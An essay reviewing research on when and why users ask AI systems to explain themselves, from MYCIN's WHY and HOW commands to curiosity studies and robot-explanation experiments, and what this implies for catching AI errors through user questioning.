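# When users ask AI systems to explain themselves, and what this means for oversight

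## What counts as asking an AI system to explain itself?

Many AI systems can give reasons for what they do, but users only sometimes ask for them. Psychologists, roboticists and researchers in human-computer interaction have run experiments to find out what makes people ask. Their results matter for safety because designers often rely on users to catch a system's mistakes, and users who see nothing to ask about will catch few of them.

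Suppose a traveller's AI assistant can read her email and book her travel. When the airline cancels her 9:00 flight, the assistant moves her to the same airline's 11:00 flight. She would have picked that flight herself, so she glances at the new time and goes back to work. In a second version, the assistant books her on a 6:00 flight the next morning, with a connection. She types "why?", learns that the assistant relied on an old email in which she said she liked early flights, and changes the booking. In a third version, the assistant books the 11:00 flight again, but it buys a new ticket for $240 when the airline would have moved her to that flight for free. Her calendar looks the same as in the first version, so she has no more reason to ask than she did then.

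### Terms

An *explanation request* is anything a user does to get the reasons for what a system did or advised, such as typing "why?" or opening a panel of reasons. Reading reasons that were already on the screen doesn't count, since the user did nothing to get them. An *on-demand explanation* is one that appears only if the user asks for it.

The traveller also has a *mental model* of the assistant, her picture of how it works and what it will do. An *expectation violation* is a mismatch between what a person predicted and what happened, whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted. *Surprise* is the person's felt or rated reaction to that mismatch. An expectation violation can occur without surprise. If the traveller never opens the new booking, the 6:00 departure still contradicts her prediction, but it cannot surprise her until she gets to the airport.

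*Outcome valence* is whether a result is good or bad for the person, regardless of whether she expected it. A free upgrade is good and unexpected. A seat on a late flight is bad, but she would expect it if she already knew that nothing earlier was left. Everyday examples of AI failure tend to be both bad and surprising, so researchers who use only such examples in an experiment cannot tell which property made people ask for an explanation.

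The word "why" is also ambiguous. The traveller may want to know why the 11:00 flight is the right one (it has a free seat and lands before her meeting) or how the assistant came to book it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, make this distinction for the models behind chatbots. The supporting details a model gives with an answer describe why the answer is correct, but not necessarily how the model arrived at it. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of responses the researchers had prepared in advance. When a response included an explanation, participants relied on the response more, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask follow-up questions. A persuasive case for an answer can apparently settle users' doubts even if they never learn how the system reached it. In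 the flight example, only an account of the process would reveal the needless ticket.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explanations of a single decision from explanations of how a system works in general. It cites work by Alam on a simulated diagnosis system, in which reasons for single decisions raised people's satisfaction immediately, while general explanations affected their final judgments of how well they understood the system. A user who asks "why?" about one booking will usually get an explanation of that booking, and may be left with much the same understanding of how the system works.

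### From a mistake to its correction

*Oversight by questioning* is any arrangement in which an error is discovered only if a user stops to question an action. Correcting the error takes five steps. The user has to notice that something is off. She has to want to know why, which she may not, because people let small oddities pass. She has to ask, which takes time and may require finding the right button. Then she has to pay attention to the answer and act on it by reversing the booking, overriding the advice or reporting the fault.

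Users must complete all five of these steps to correct an error, so even modest failure rates compound quickly. If users complete each step 80% of the time, given that they completed the earlier ones, they correct only about a third of the errors (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a high rate of requests for explanations is weak evidence that oversight works.

When a system shows explanations automatically, users don't have to ask for them, but the other steps, such as reading the explanation, remain. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion (with an explanation in most conditions), and then gave a final answer. To check attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation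 telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The case was easy and the suggestion matched the first choice of everyone who saw it, so they had little reason to read on.

Acting on the answer can also fail. When participants in the same study had started with the right answer and the AI system suggested the wrong one, they switched to the wrong one 34% of the time, even though the disagreement was visible.

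Users do not always follow the steps in order. A user who notices a mistake can fix it directly, as the traveller could by rebooking the flight herself without telling the assistant. This counts as a correction without an explanation request, so a study that logs only requests will not record it.

### What studies measure

Researchers have used quite different measurements as evidence of when people want explanations. Each one captures a different part of the chain.

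| Measure | Step it captures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated wish for an explanation | Wanting to know, loosely | Whether the user would spend any effort to get one |
| Curiosity rating | Wanting to know | Whether the user would ask |
| Click or typed request | Asking | Whether the user read the answer |
| Reading time | Attending | Whether the user understood it |
| Interruption, such as cancelling or going back | Noticing, sometimes acting | Whether the user wanted a reason at all |
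| Final decision | Acting | Whether the explanation had any part in it |

When people are asked whether they want an explanation, many say yes because agreeing takes no effort. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "why-not mentality": people who are offered an explanation tend to accept it whether or not they need it. Open questions avoid this problem, but they require people to imagine what they might have wanted. In an earlier study, Deters and others let participants open explanations at any point in a program and logged which ones they opened. This measures real demand more closely, but someone must first write an explanation for every part of the program.

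Ratings are meant to measure *explanation-seeking curiosity*, the state of wanting to know why something is so. They need careful wording. *MetaExplainer* (2025), which presents a system for generating several types of explanation, includes a questionnaire statement that the user was surprised by the AI's actions and wants to know what they missed. Someone who agrees with it reports both surprise and curiosity, so the item cannot show whether one leads to the other.

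Clicks are firmer evidence, but they don't show why the user clicked. *XNLI* (2023) describes a tool that turns typed questions about data into charts and can show how it interpreted each question. Participants opened the explanation about as often for results they had expected (125 of 149, or 84%) as for results they had not (79 of 95, or 83%). But they opened it to confirm the expected results and to find the fault in the unexpected ones, and they then adjusted the tool's interpretation for 30% of the expected results and 44% of the unexpected ones. Explanations were this tool's main feature, so users of ordinary software would probably open them far less often.

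Longer explanations take longer to read, so comparisons of reading time are safer within one format. Spillner and colleagues found that people spent about four times as long on their final answer with a text explanation as with none, and they attributed much of that to the time it takes to read a text.

Interruptions are the hardest behaviour to interpret. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people what they did when they needed an explanation from software they had recently used. More than half of the 156 behaviours that participants described were interruptions of the task, most often moving back and forth through the program or cancelling an action. Some participants instead described events in the system, and Deters and colleagues give the example of a navigation app suggesting a different route from the usual one. Because the survey asked only about times when people needed an explanation,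 it cannot show how often people cancel something without wanting one.

Some experiments record both whether people look at the available evidence and what they do afterwards. In one experiment from the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw a factual claim along with an AI system's verdict and its degree of certainty. They could click to open the evidence, and they then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They also reported which information they had relied on.

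### WHY and HOW in the first expert systems

Requests for AI systems to explain themselves began about fifty years ago as a debugging aid. In the early 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules from specialists) that advised physicians on treating infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by the project's members, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed, in programming code, the rule the program was working on. The group then had the rules translated into English so physicians could read them. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added a second one, HOW.

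*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts a physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY instead of answering. The program first prints its interpretation of the question, because WHY alone could mean several things. Then it prints the facts it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, followed by the rule that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next goal, identifying the organism. HOW works in the other direction, showing the grounds for a stated fact. For the stain result, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

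Both commands used a record that the group called the history tree, which held every goal the program had pursued, the rules it had tried for each, and whether each rule had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. Scott and colleagues wanted an explanation facility to cover nine kinds of question, including why a program had *not* used some piece of information. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, later drew on social science to argue that why-questions in general have this contrastive form, asking why one thing happened instead of another.

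William Clancey found a gap in MYCIN's explanation facility when he tried to teach medical students with it. He writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that WHY meant "Why do you want this information?" The program could answer by citing a rule, but it could not explain why the rule was sound. For example, MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but none of that reasoning was in the program. Sometimes there was no medical reason to give, since MYCIN often asked one question before another only because its developers had entered the rules in that order. *Explanation and dialogue* adds that a printed chain of rules helps only a reader who already knows a good deal about the rules.

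Today's chatbots readily defend their answers, but the defence may have little to do with how they reached them. MYCIN had the opposite limitation, since it could show the steps it actually took to reach a conclusion but could not defend the conclusion. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, from the same period as MYCIN, required a program both to explain what it was doing and to justify why.

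### When people used these facilities

The builders of expert systems assumed that users wanted explanations. They had some support, since 200 physicians surveyed by the MYCIN group ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program. But the survey measured only what physicians said they wanted, which is the weakest of the measures above. Dhaliwal's 1993 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, pointed out that nobody had shown that users of such systems consulted explanations or benefited from doing so.

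Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts make financial judgments with the help of an expert system. Experts used as large a share of the available explanations as novices did, but favoured different kinds. Agreement with the system mattered more. People used the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system very strongly or hardly at all, and the most somewhere in between. People who strongly agree have little to ask about. A plausible reading is that those who hardly agree think the advice is hopeless and dismiss it without wanting its reasons. If so, people can also stop asking questions when the advice clashes strongly enough with what they expected.

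Two years later, Mao's *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* compared two versions of a financial-analysis system that contained the same information. One offered its explanations through hypertext links and the other as ordinary text. Mao logged the requests of 26 professionals and 29 students and had them think aloud as they worked. Both groups requested more of the deeper explanations and made more accurate decisions when they had links. The number of requests depends on the interface as well as on how much people want to know, so comparing request rates across two products requires knowing how many clicks a request takes in each.

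Gregor and Benbasat's *Explanations from intelligent systems* brought this work together in 1999 and concluded that explanations matter to users on three occasions: when they perceive an anomaly, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. The traveller who finds herself on a 6:00 departure has perceived an anomaly. A new travel agent who asks why the assistant avoids short connections wants to learn. A traveller asked to choose between two fares may need to know what "non-refundable" covers before she can answer. Gregor's *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* found evidence for the third occasion in a study of 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more when the problem required them to work with the system to solve it.

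Gregor and Benbasat qualified this by saying that people will not use explanations that take too much effort to get. They recommended showing explanations automatically wherever that would not be obtrusive.

Of their three occasions for asking, only the anomaly depends on something going against the user's expectations. A system that predicts what its user expects and acts accordingly would therefore remove anomalies first, and its user might still want to learn. But someone who wants to learn asks about whatever interests them, so a question about the traveller's $240 ticket would come up only by chance.

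## What makes people ask "why" at all?

Anomalies and the wish to learn prompt questions about many things besides expert systems, and psychologists have spent decades trying to work out how much each matters. Most facts prompt no question. *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2020) gives the example of a tree 57 feet tall. Hardly anyone would wonder why it is that height, but someone who believed the species never grew past 50 feet might.

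### Failure or surprise

The older research is about attribution, the psychologists' term for how people decide what caused an outcome. In five experiments reported in 1981, Wong and Weiner had participants write down the questions that came to mind after a real or imagined success or failure. Participants were most likely to look for a cause when the outcome was both bad and unexpected. They tended to look for the cause in themselves after a failure and in their circumstances after a success. If people react to tools in the same way, some users will respond to a bad result by asking themselves what they typed wrong, and will never ask the system anything.

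When people ask why after a failure, whether of an AI or of something else, it is hard to tell whether they are reacting to the bad outcome or to the surprise. *What triggers causal attributions?* (Bohner, Bless and colleagues, 1988) pointed out that people consider unpleasant events less likely than pleasant ones. *Erwartungsbildung, Überraschung und Attribution im Leistungskontext* (Gendolla, 2001) gave a reason for this: people expect what they want, especially when the result is important to them. An important failure therefore surprises them most.

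To separate the effects of outcome and expectancy, an experimenter needs unexpected successes and expected failures. Bohner and colleagues varied the two factors independently and found that failure led to more thinking about causes than success did, regardless of how likely people had thought the outcome was. Kanazawa (1992), in *Outcome or expectancy?*, came to the opposite conclusion. Kanazawa argued that earlier researchers had either manipulated the two factors badly or prompted the thinking they wanted to observe. In an experiment with 44 people, only expectancy had an independent effect on spontaneous thinking about causes. Kanazawa then tested 100 people and got the same result for spontaneous thinking, but the outcome did affect people's search for causes when that search was not spontaneous.

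So expectancy seems to better explain why people start wondering without a prompt, while outcome valence may matter once somebody else has raised the question. The evidence is not strong, because a sample of only 44 participants would probably reveal only a fairly large effect of outcome, and both experiments studied people explaining outcomes in a laboratory.

Research on surprise fits with this. According to *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise*, a review of tests of a 1997 model, unexpected events cause surprise, and whether they are good or bad probably makes no independent difference. An unexpected event automatically interrupts a person's thinking and draws her attention. She often goes on to analyse its causes, but not always. So of the five steps from a mistake to its correction, surprise mainly helps with noticing. Wanting to know why is a further step, and it seems to depend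 on more than surprise.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Liquin and Lombrozo call surprise a *backward-looking* trigger because it depends on how an event compares with what a person already believed. *Forward-looking* triggers depend on what the person expects to get from an answer, such as whether it will teach them something or be useful later. Explanations take time to find and absorb, so curiosity would be most useful if it were strongest when an explanation was likely to be worth the effort.

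People could achieve much of this without predicting what they will learn. Surprising things are often worth learning about, so a person who followed her surprise would do fairly well. If curiosity works this way, a researcher who already knows how surprising and unfamiliar someone finds a fact should predict her curiosity only a little better by also knowing what she expects to learn from an explanation of it.

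Backward-looking triggers are also easy to confuse with one another. *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2024) gives the example of a person who notices an unfamiliar flag outside a neighbour's house and forgets to look it up. The next day the flag is no longer new to her, but she still doesn't know what it means. She should be less curious on the second day if novelty drives curiosity, but just as curious if uncertainty does.

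To compare the triggers, Liquin and Lombrozo randomly selected 40 "why" questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them. In their first study, 195 American adults each saw eight of the questions. They rated their curiosity about each answer on a seven-point scale and each question on 13 possible triggers. After some arithmetic to distract them, they chose three of their eight questions and read the answers. This choice is the closest thing in the study to asking for an explanation.

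The table shows the main triggers and what each one predicted when the analysis held the others constant.

| Trigger | Direction | Curiosity | Choice (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated learning: the answer would teach me something new | Forward | Higher | 1.44 |
| Learning potential: there is something to learn here, even if I know it already | Forward | Higher | No clear effect |
| Future utility: the answer would be useful to me later | Forward | Higher | No clear effect |
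| Expertise: answering takes special knowledge | Forward | Higher | No clear effect |
| Information gap: I am not confident that I know the answer | Backward | Higher | 1.26 |
| Surprise: the fact is surprising | Backward | Higher | 1.17 |
| Map mismatch: the fact fits badly with my beliefs | Backward | Lower | No clear effect |
| Novelty: the fact is new to me | Backward | No clear effect | No clear effect |
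| Negative valence: the fact is a bad thing | Neither | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Participants chose three questions out of eight, so an average question had a 0.375 probability of being chosen and odds of 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. Here, an *odds ratio* is the number that multiplies a question's odds when its rating goes up by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary). A ratio of 1 means no effect.

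Curiosity had an odds ratio of 1.69, so a question that aroused one standard deviation more curiosity than average raised the probability from 37.5% to about 50%. By the same arithmetic, an extra standard deviation of anticipated learning raised it to about 46%, of the information gap to 43%, and of surprise to 41%. The effect of surprise was barely detectable, since the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 1.01 to 1.37.

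The result for map mismatch looks odd, because facts that clashed with people's beliefs made them slightly *less* curious. Similarly, Dhaliwal found that people who hardly agreed with an expert system used few of its explanations. Liquin and Lombrozo are cautious about their result because somebody had wanted an answer to every question they used, so a clash with existing beliefs might still affect which questions occur to people in the first place. They also tested George Loewenstein's influential theory that curiosity peaks at a modest information gap, wide enough to show that there is something to learn but narrow enough to close. They found a curve, but it was so shallow that a straight line described the data nearly as well.

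Negative valence had no clear effect on curiosity or choice, even in analyses that left out the other triggers. Liquin and Lombrozo think the questions they used are a plausible reason. Attribution researchers usually study events that matter to the person, such as a failed test. These questions were about low-stakes topics, such as crackling ice cubes, and didn't concern anyone's success or failure at reaching a goal. The null result is therefore weak evidence about a traveller whose own trip has just gone wrong.

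### From curiosity to choice

Liquin and Lombrozo could explain 21% of the variation in people's curiosity ratings using only the backward-looking triggers, and 51% after adding the forward-looking ones. Curiosity evidently depends on more than surprise. But for people's choices of which answers to read, adding the forward-looking triggers raised the figure only from 5% to 9%.

Some of this gap comes from how the study measured curiosity and choice. Participants rated their curiosity and their expected learning in the same sitting and on similar scales, which can make the ratings agree more than the underlying states do. The choice was a yes or no for each question, and everyone had to say yes to exactly three, whether they were curious about all eight questions or none. Variance explained also means something slightly different for a yes-or-no choice than for a rating, so the percentages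 are not strictly comparable.

Even so, the gap suggests caution in predicting what users will do from what they find surprising. Surprise, novelty, uncertainty and the other backward-looking ratings together accounted for a twentieth of the variation in what people chose to find out. Asking was also easy for the participants, who had no button to find, no work to interrupt and a guaranteed answer. They could not decline to ask, so the study shows which questions people prefer when they are going to ask some, but not how often a surprise makes someone stop working to ask.

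### Familiar facts and new events

In their second study, with 187 adults, Liquin and Lombrozo added questions that people would not normally ask, such as why dogs are a type of canine. They built these questions from a database of common knowledge. Largely the same triggers predicted curiosity about these questions as about the ones from Reddit.

They then looked for sets of ratings that rose and fell together, and found three. The first concerned learning about the thing in question. The second concerned what they call *export*, which is whether the answer would apply to other cases or be useful in future. The third, the backward-looking set, consisted of surprise and novelty. Taken separately, the learning set accounted for 20% of the variance in curiosity, export for 18%, and the backward-looking set for only 6%. The information gap grouped with learning. That makes sense, since a person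 who knows that she doesn't know the answer can expect to learn something from it, whereas she may or may not learn anything more from a surprising fact.

Surprise predicted curiosity much better when people were reacting to something they had not seen before. In part of the third study, 128 adults rated "why" questions that Reddit users had posted under photographs, such as why only one of two dogs on a snowy hill was on a leash. The backward-looking set accounted for 23% of the variance in curiosity, compared with 19% for learning and 6% for export. When another 114 adults rated questions about familiar things, learning accounted for 31% and the backward-looking set for 11%.

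A user who sees what an AI system has just done is reacting to a particular new event, which makes her more like the people looking at photographs than the people wondering about ice cubes. Surprise may therefore matter more to her curiosity than the first study suggests, though learning also mattered in the photograph study.

### Surprise with nothing to learn

All of these results are correlations between people's own ratings. *Quantifying Curiosity* (Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, 2020) instead calculated how surprising each event in a task should be and how much there was to learn from asking about it. Participants watched miners dig 50 times in two mines, and each dig produced either gold or rocks. On 30% of digs, a bandit stole any gold and left rocks. After every dig, participants rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened.

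In the first experiment, when the bandit stayed away, the rich mine yielded gold on 70% of digs and the poor mine on 30%. A participant who has learned these rates expects gold from the poor mine with a probability of only 0.21, which is the 0.7 chance that the bandit stays away times the 0.3 chance of gold when he does. Finding gold there is therefore a large surprise, 0.79 above her expectation on a scale where gold counts as 1 and rocks as 0. But she would learn nothing by asking about the bandit, because the bandit never leaves gold.

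Rocks from the rich mine surprise her less. She expected gold with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the result differs from her expectation by 0.49. But now the rocks have two possible causes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bandit was responsible is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.59. She is close to as unsure as she could be, and knowing the cause would also help her judge how good the mine is.

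Liquin and colleagues calculated these quantities for every dig, using a model that estimated the mines' rates from the results so far. They defined expected learning as *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty. If *p* is the probability that the bandit intervened, the uncertainty about whether it did is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). This is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, and greatest when *p* is one half. They also calculated how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the mine.

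Among 101 adults, these two measures of expected learning accounted for 32.5% of the variance in curiosity. Adding surprise and existing uncertainty about the mine raised the figure only to 33%. In a second experiment, 99 adults watched sequences of choices that people had made in an earlier study, and the corresponding figures were 30% and 31%. Surprise had a small independent effect in both experiments but barely improved the predictions.

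Part of this is almost obvious. After gold, participants already knew that the bandit had not intervened, and people are seldom curious about a question they can answer. The task also could not separate uncertainty about the bandit from expected learning about the bandit, because an answer would remove all of the uncertainty, making the two equal. Only the bad result, rocks, left participants anything to wonder about, so the task could not separate curiosity from disappointment either.

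A later experiment dealt with the last of these problems. In *Developmental Change in What Elicits Curiosity* (Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, 2021), 55 adults and 55 children aged five to nine chose between two virtual candy machines, while a squirrel interfered on a third of the turns. The squirrel took candy from some participants and gave candy to others. Participants whose squirrel took candy were more curious after getting nothing, and those whose squirrel gave candy were more curious after getting some. In both groups, people were more curious about the result that could have had two causes, whether it was good or bad. Virtual candy is a very low stake, though, so a serious personal failure might still raise curiosity in its own right.

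Adults in this experiment were more curious when there was more to learn, and surprise had an additional effect under only one of the four definitions tested. Children were a little less curious after surprising results, with uncertainty and expected learning held constant.

Liquin and colleagues describe surprise as a "heuristic cue". It is probably easier to work out than expected learning, because one only has to compare what happened with what one already believed, and it is usually a reasonable guide. But it can mislead. In their example, a child watches cars go by and wonders whether the colours form a pattern. Each new car surprises the child, but there is no pattern to find.

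### Which violations arouse most curiosity

Expectation violations also differ in kind. An alligator under the bed is very unlikely, but a talking alligator contradicts a basic belief about what animals are. Lewry, Gorucu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally counterintuitive stimuli trigger greater curiosity than merely improbable stimuli*, asked 77 adults and 36 young children to pick which things they would like to learn more about. The options included both kinds of violation, ordinary things, and things that broke several basic beliefs.

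More surprise brings more curiosity only up to a point. Adults and five-year-olds picked unlikely things over ordinary ones, and things that contradicted one basic belief over things that were merely unlikely. But they did not reliably prefer things that contradicted several beliefs to things that contradicted one.

If the same is true of software, a user's curiosity should depend on what sort of belief an action contradicts. A traveller should be more curious when an assistant books a flight for a trip she never mentioned, which contradicts her idea of what the assistant does, than when it books one at an unusual hour, which is only unlikely. The needless $240 ticket also goes against her expectations, but she doesn't ask about it because she never notices it.

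### What this predicts for a trusted system

In their 2024 commentary, Liquin and Lombrozo argue that people respond to novelty, surprise and uncertainty because these are imperfect signs that there is something useful to learn. They cite other research in which people were curious about uncertain things mainly when the answers were likely to be useful, and curiosity rose and fell with how quickly people's predictions were improving.

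If surprise is one of several cues people use to judge whether asking is worthwhile, users should ask a trusted system fewer questions, even about actions that surprise them. Suppose the traveller's assistant has handled fifty bookings well and then picks an odd flight. She may be surprised but still assume that it had a sensible reason and that she would gain little from hearing it. She would also ask most of her questions in the early weeks, while each answer still helps her predict what the assistant will do. Later, she would ask mainly when she needed the answer for something, such as justifying a fare to her employer.

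She may also overestimate how well she understands it. Liquin and Lombrozo cite experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which participants greatly overestimated how well they understood zippers and helicopters until they had to explain them. People who think they understand something are unlikely to feel surprised or notice a gap in their knowledge, either of which would make them curious, even when they would benefit from knowing more. Long experience with a reliable assistant could plausibly create the same false confidence.

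Not asking can be reasonable. Suppose the traveller believes that one booking in 500 contains a hidden mistake that would cost her $240, the price of her ticket. If an explanation always exposed the mistake, asking every time would save her an average of 48 cents per booking, which is hardly worth a minute of reading. But if the true rate is one in 20, asking would save her $12 per booking, and she would find this out only by asking about bookings that look fine.

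## Do users ask more when an AI system surprises them?

People who design explanations for AI systems often assume that users ask more when a system surprises them. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that helps bake a birthday cake and then leaves it on the patio. An owner who asks "Why did you put the cake outside?" already knows that the cake has to stay cool. She wants to know why it isn't in the fridge, where she expected it, and the answer is that it was too big to fit. Spillner and colleagues argue that when people generally trust such a system and still ask about something it did, they are probably surprised. They offer no new data for this. They cite a survey by Liao and others, but it surveyed AI practitioners, so it shows what practitioners believe about users.

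Surprise could make a user more likely to ask for an explanation. Surprised users could also account for most of the requests a system receives, but the first claim can be true without the second. If surprises are rare and people often ask for other reasons, surprise could double the chance of a question and still prompt only a small share of questions. Most of the research tests only whether surprised people are more likely to want an explanation.

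### A robot in the kitchen

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) showed 33 students, doctoral researchers and faculty members a picture of a kitchen and asked them to imagine a robot doing a chore there and behaving oddly. In the paper's main example, the user tells the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher without them because it can't open the door while holding anything. Participants rated their surprise from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) and said whether they would like the robot to explain itself.

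Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a model in which each extra point of surprise multiplies the odds of a yes by the same number. That number was 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. The odds at a surprise score of zero were 0.22, which gives the equation

odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30^surprise

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability. If the analysis used the ratings as participants gave them, someone not at all surprised (a score of 1) has odds of 0.726, or a probability of 42%. Someone extremely surprised (a score of 5) has odds of about 86, or a probability of 99%. Analysts sometimes shift a scale like this to start at zero, which would lower every figure. The paper describes the scale as running from 1 to 5, so the middle column below is more likely to be right.

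| Surprise rating | Wants an explanation, if scored 1 to 5 | Wants an explanation, if scored 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all) | 42% | 18% |
| 2 | 71% | 42% |
| 3 | 89% | 71% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% |
| 5 (extremely) | 99% | 96% |

Nearly everyone who was very surprised wanted an explanation. Low surprise ratings are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues wrote every scenario to be unexpected. Even participants who rated their surprise at 1 were reading about an odd action, and the study included no ordinary chore for comparison. Yes answers were also common overall. The reported fit statistics correspond to 93 yeses in 120 answers, or 78%, which is unsurprising when saying yes takes no effort.

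The size of the effect is uncertain too. Going from the bottom of the surprise scale to the top multiplies the odds by about 119, with a confidence interval from about 14 to about 1,000. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people, some of whom may say yes to any offer of an explanation, and surprise was the regression's only predictor.

A bigger problem is that the same people rated their surprise and said whether they wanted an explanation. A participant who works out that the robot needs its hands free will probably be less surprised, and she has nothing left to ask. Surprise could then predict the wish for an explanation mainly because both depend on whether participants can guess the reason. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary participants' expectations, for example by letting some of them watch the robot load the dishwasher several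 times beforehand.

Participants gave an average usefulness rating of 4.38 out of 5 to explanations that named the circumstances behind the action, such as the closed door, but only 1.59 to explanations that named the general goal. Wang and colleagues used these findings to design a robot that decides when to explain. For each action, it keeps a list of the actions a user expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it, so the same sequence never triggers another explanation. An assistant built this way would explain to the traveller once why it had bought a new ticket after a cancellation, but wouldn't explain when it did the same after later cancellations.

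### Expected and unexpected outputs

In an earlier experiment that did compare expected and unexpected outputs, Riveiro and Thill (2022, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*) showed people scenarios in which a program sorted texts into categories. One group picked the explanation they wanted from a list, and another described it in their own words.

When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. They had nothing to lose by accepting one, so their refusal is better evidence of what they wanted than acceptance would have been. Most of the minority who did want an explanation wanted to know which features of the text had led to the output.

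When the output did not match their expectations, people wanted different explanations, and those choosing from the list agreed less about which. Those using their own words slightly favored an explanation of how the system's internal workings had produced the output. This does not fit the cake example well, because such an explanation may not answer a surprised person who is really asking "why this instead of what I expected?" People who see a strange output may start to doubt the whole system and want to know how it works.

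People also want to know different things depending on exactly what looked wrong. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The failure had six versions, and participants thought the robot should explain itself in all of them. They wanted to know why it had disobeyed when it shook its head without moving its arm, and they wanted to know about its earlier behaviour when it did nothing at all. Since the robot failed every time, the experiment cannot show how many people would have wanted an explanation of a success.

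### Disagreeing without asking

Users who disagree with an AI system may not ask it to explain itself. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area with no technical training in AI, using storyboards about AI systems that estimated a house's price, predicted diabetes, drove a car or identified birds. When the AI's prediction clashed with their own, most participants wanted to know why. But some lost trust in the system and would not check its explanations if they were confident in their own judgment. Others preferred a second opinion or a human expert.

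This supports the suggestion that Dhaliwal's strongest dissenters used few explanations because they had already dismissed the advice. Users who doubt their own judgment seem to want explanations more. One person in the *EUCA* study said that if the AI was highly certain, they would want to know why their own estimate was wrong. A user who dismisses bad advice avoids that mistake, but nobody finds out what caused it, and the next user may be less confident and accept the advice.

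When the prediction matched what participants expected, they had less reason to look further, and some were willing to accept it without an explanation. Others still wanted an explanation because they could use it, so making a system predictable would not eliminate these requests. For example, a seller who agreed with the estimated price of her house might want reasons to give a buyer who called it too high, and someone who expected a high risk of diabetes might want to know how to lower it.

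Users can also make up their own explanation. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), participants worked on a problem with an AI that made some of the moves. When asked what they disliked about it, five participants brought up the need for explanations without being asked about them, and one suspected the AI of choosing wrong moves on purpose. Five is a small number to go on, though.

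### When a system knows too much

Social media recommendations can surprise people by being right. *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2025) reports interviews with 30 people who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. They mostly wanted explanations when Facebook showed them something unfamiliar or irrelevant, as one would expect if surprise makes people want explanations.

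But worries about privacy also made participants want explanations of familiar content. One person understood why Facebook recommended products they had searched for on the site, but not how it could show them things they had only thought about or discussed with a friend. These recommendations fitted their interests but contradicted their mental model of what Facebook could know about them.

So users will not necessarily ask fewer questions, at least at first, when a system gets better at predicting what they want. A traveller whose assistant picks the seat she was about to ask for may well wonder how it knew. But she would be asking where it got its information, and the answer might not help her judge whether it had wasted her money.

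These interviews are weak evidence about behaviour. Most of the participants were students, and most had never seen an explanation of a recommendation. The interviewers introduced the idea with examples from shopping and film sites, then asked what people thought. Participants could name occasions when they would like to know more, but someone annoyed by an irrelevant post can scroll past it without asking why they were shown it.

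### Counting questions

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 participants six short videos filmed from inside a car. They told participants that the car was driving itself, although the footage came from ordinary drivers. After each video, participants could type questions to the car, and a researcher posing as the car typed the answers.

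Participants asked more than 300 questions. Two of the six videos showed an uneventful drive, and participants asked few or no questions about those. The other four showed crashes and near misses, which are bad as well as unexpected, so we cannot attribute the difference to surprise alone. But it does show that people can find little to ask about a system that seems to be working normally, even with an open invitation to ask and nothing else to do.

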